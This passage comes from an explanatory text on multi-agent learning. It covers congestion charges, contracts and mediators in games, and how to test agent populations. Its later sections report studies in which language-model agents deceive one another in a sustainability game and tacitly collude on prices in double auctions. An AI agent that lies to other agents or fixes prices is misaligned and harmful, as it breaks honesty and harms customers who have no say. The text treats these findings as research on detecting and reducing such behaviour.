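These learners are less independent than they may appear. They divide time into the same epochs, keep their strategies fixed within each one and restart the repeated game together to collect data. This shared timing is close to the synchronisation that den Boer and colleagues criticised in the earlier pricing experiments. Each learner also needs a model of the game.

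### Charging for the harm to others

A better learning rule may not help when the only equilibrium is bad. Feedback on untried actions stops short-sighted sellers from settling together on high prices, but it would not stop users from overloading a service, because no user bears the delay it causes the others. A charge for that delay can give users a reason to use the service less.

With a charge of c per unit, optimiser i earns x_i(1 − X − c), and its payoff changes with its own use at the rate 1 − X − x_i − c. If this is zero for all N optimisers, total use is X = N(1 − c)/(N + 1). It equals the optimum of 1/2 when

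c = (N − 1)/(2N)

For ten optimisers the charge is 0.45. At the optimum each uses 0.05, so the other nine use 0.45 in total, which equals the loss that an extra unit of use causes them.

The charge restores the total payoff, but it leaves the users worse off unless they get the money back. After paying, each keeps only 0.0025, compared with 0.0083 without the charge, and the regulator collects 0.225. If the regulator divides this equally, each user ends up with 0.025. But each user then recovers a tenth of whatever it pays, which weakens the charge by a tenth. A charge of 0.5 corrects for this, whatever the number of users. Refunds in proportion to use would cancel the charge.

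To set a fixed charge without refunds, the regulator, which could be the service's operator, must know how many users there are and what a unit is worth when the service is empty. If that value falls in a straight line as traffic rises, the regulator does not need to know how steeply. It must also measure each user's consumption. If it gives equal refunds, it must stop one user from posing as several. The table shows the effect of a 0.45 charge without refunds when conditions differ from those the regulator assumed.

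| True conditions | Correct charge | Share of best total payoff with a charge of 0.45 | Share with no charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 users, a unit worth 1 when empty | 0.45 | 100% | 33% |
| 2 users, a unit worth 1 when empty | 0.25 | 93% | 89% |
| 100 users, a unit worth 1 when empty | 0.495 | 99% | 4% |
| 10 users, a unit worth 2 when empty | 0.90 | 83% | 33% |
| 10 users, a unit worth 0.5 when empty | 0.225 | 33% | 33% |

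Misjudging the number of users does little harm here, but misjudging the value can do a lot. Charging twice the right amount is exactly as bad as charging nothing, because it causes as much underuse as there would otherwise be overuse. The regulator can avoid needing to know the value by continuously updating each user's charge per unit to X − x_i, the current use by everyone else. It then needs to know only the traffic and how much each extra unit slows the service.

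A fixed charge moves the equilibrium but does not change how strongly the users react to one another, so it does not stop oscillations. Ten users that all switch to their best responses at once will still swing between using nothing and overloading the service.

### Contracts and mediators

Players can sometimes change the game themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When the games were unmodified and played once, every model defected throughout. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repeated play with the same partner, repeated play with changing partners whose records are visible, contracts, or a mediator.

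A contract makes players pay one another depending on what they do. In the prisoner's dilemma with the two caps, suppose a player who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 2 instead of 4, and a lone cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player now gets 1 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. Any payment above 1 would make defecting the dominated action.

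A mediator chooses actions for the players that delegate to it, following a plan they know in advance. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, but defects for a player that delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, and it gives a player a payoff of 3 instead of 1 if the other player delegates too. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing by delegating alone.

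Contracts and mediation produced the most cooperation. Repetition was much less effective when partners varied. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The mechanisms therefore differ in whether the models reach the good equilibrium and stay there. The models gave mostly self-interested reasons for their choices. In simulated populations where models with higher payoffs spread, cooperation increased. Similar pressure led to selfish programs in Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had none of these mechanisms.

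Agents may also refuse to adopt a rule that would help them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of the fishing simulation GovSim in which five agents could discuss rules, write them as short programs and vote on them. The programs could fine agents for large catches, move resources between them or expel a member. In the harshest condition, fishing alone could not support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. This is a severe test of self-government, because a rule that sacrifices someone is harder to agree on than a limit that slightly reduces everyone's catch.

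### Promises, lies and price-fixing

Even a non-binding message can help in a stag hunt. With the payoffs used here, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing by falsely promising to hunt stag. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version, a hare hunter gets 2 if its partner hunts stag and 1.5 if not, so it has a reason to promise to hunt stag whatever it plans to do. The incentive to lie is even stronger in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector gets 4 if its partner believes the promise and cooperates, and 1 if the partner defects.

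Language-model agents sometimes act on such incentives. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a competitive sustainability game deceived one another even when the rules did not explicitly allow lying. Communication did more to change the form of their conflict than to reduce it.

Sellers can use the same tools to fix prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes 30-round auctions in which language-model sellers could message one another in some auctions but not in others. Sellers who could send messages asked for more than the competitive price on average, and their asking prices grew more alike. Those who couldn't did not price above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. The sellers that communicated earned less in total, though towards the end they got better at profiting from their high asking prices.

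Contracts and mediators carry the same risk, because two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A contract that makes a price-cutter compensate its rival would enforce a cartel. A mediator that sets both shops' prices would be the kind of common pricing algorithm that California's law covers. Whether to allow a channel therefore depends on who would be harmed by what the agents agree. Assistants could share data about traffic on a service and ease congestion for everyone, while sellers who share their planned prices can harm customers who have no say.

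Instructions can counteract some of this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that prompting agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered prices to about $1.03 to $1.05, close to marginal cost and below the one-shot Nash price. Each seller could have earned more by charging a higher price, so sellers would have little reason to add such a prompt unless required to.

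### Testing the whole group

A developer has to test agents together to find these problems. Before release, it can simulate a population of agents and compare the result with what a planner controlling every agent could achieve, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with their energy agents.

Success among copies of one model is weak evidence that a group will do well. In Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game, contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every level of risk short of certainty, even when everyone would be better off reaching the target. The researchers ran 3,950 games, covering groups of copies, models with scripted partners, and every pairing of five models in every split of the six seats. With scripted partners, they could find a model's exact best reply by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of its ten moves. Some models' contributions could not raise their own payoff,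 which revealed habits that success in an ordinary game would hide.

The tests should include groups as large as those expected in use. A step size that is stable with two optimisers can cause large swings with ten, and in a stag hunt, fewer starting points lead to cooperation as the number of hunters needed grows. The tests also need many different starting points. If 5 per cent of starting points lead to a bad outcome, 20 random runs have a 36 per cent chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Each run must also be long enough for a temporary state to end. After release, regret audits can identify some sellers that keep prices high, but they will not flag users who overload a service.

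Varying the mix of models is important because its effect is hard to predict. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that differences between agents generally weakened tacit collusion, but differences in model size could strengthen it because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Lee found the highest profits in a market that mixed Gemini and Claude sellers. Lee also cites work by Fish and colleagues in which seemingly harmless changes to a prompt's wording affected how much agents colluded. The mix can also change after release if agents choose their own partners. Papachristou and Yuan, also cited by Lee, found that language models forming networks tended to link to similar models, so a population that was well mixed in testing might separate into clusters of the same model.
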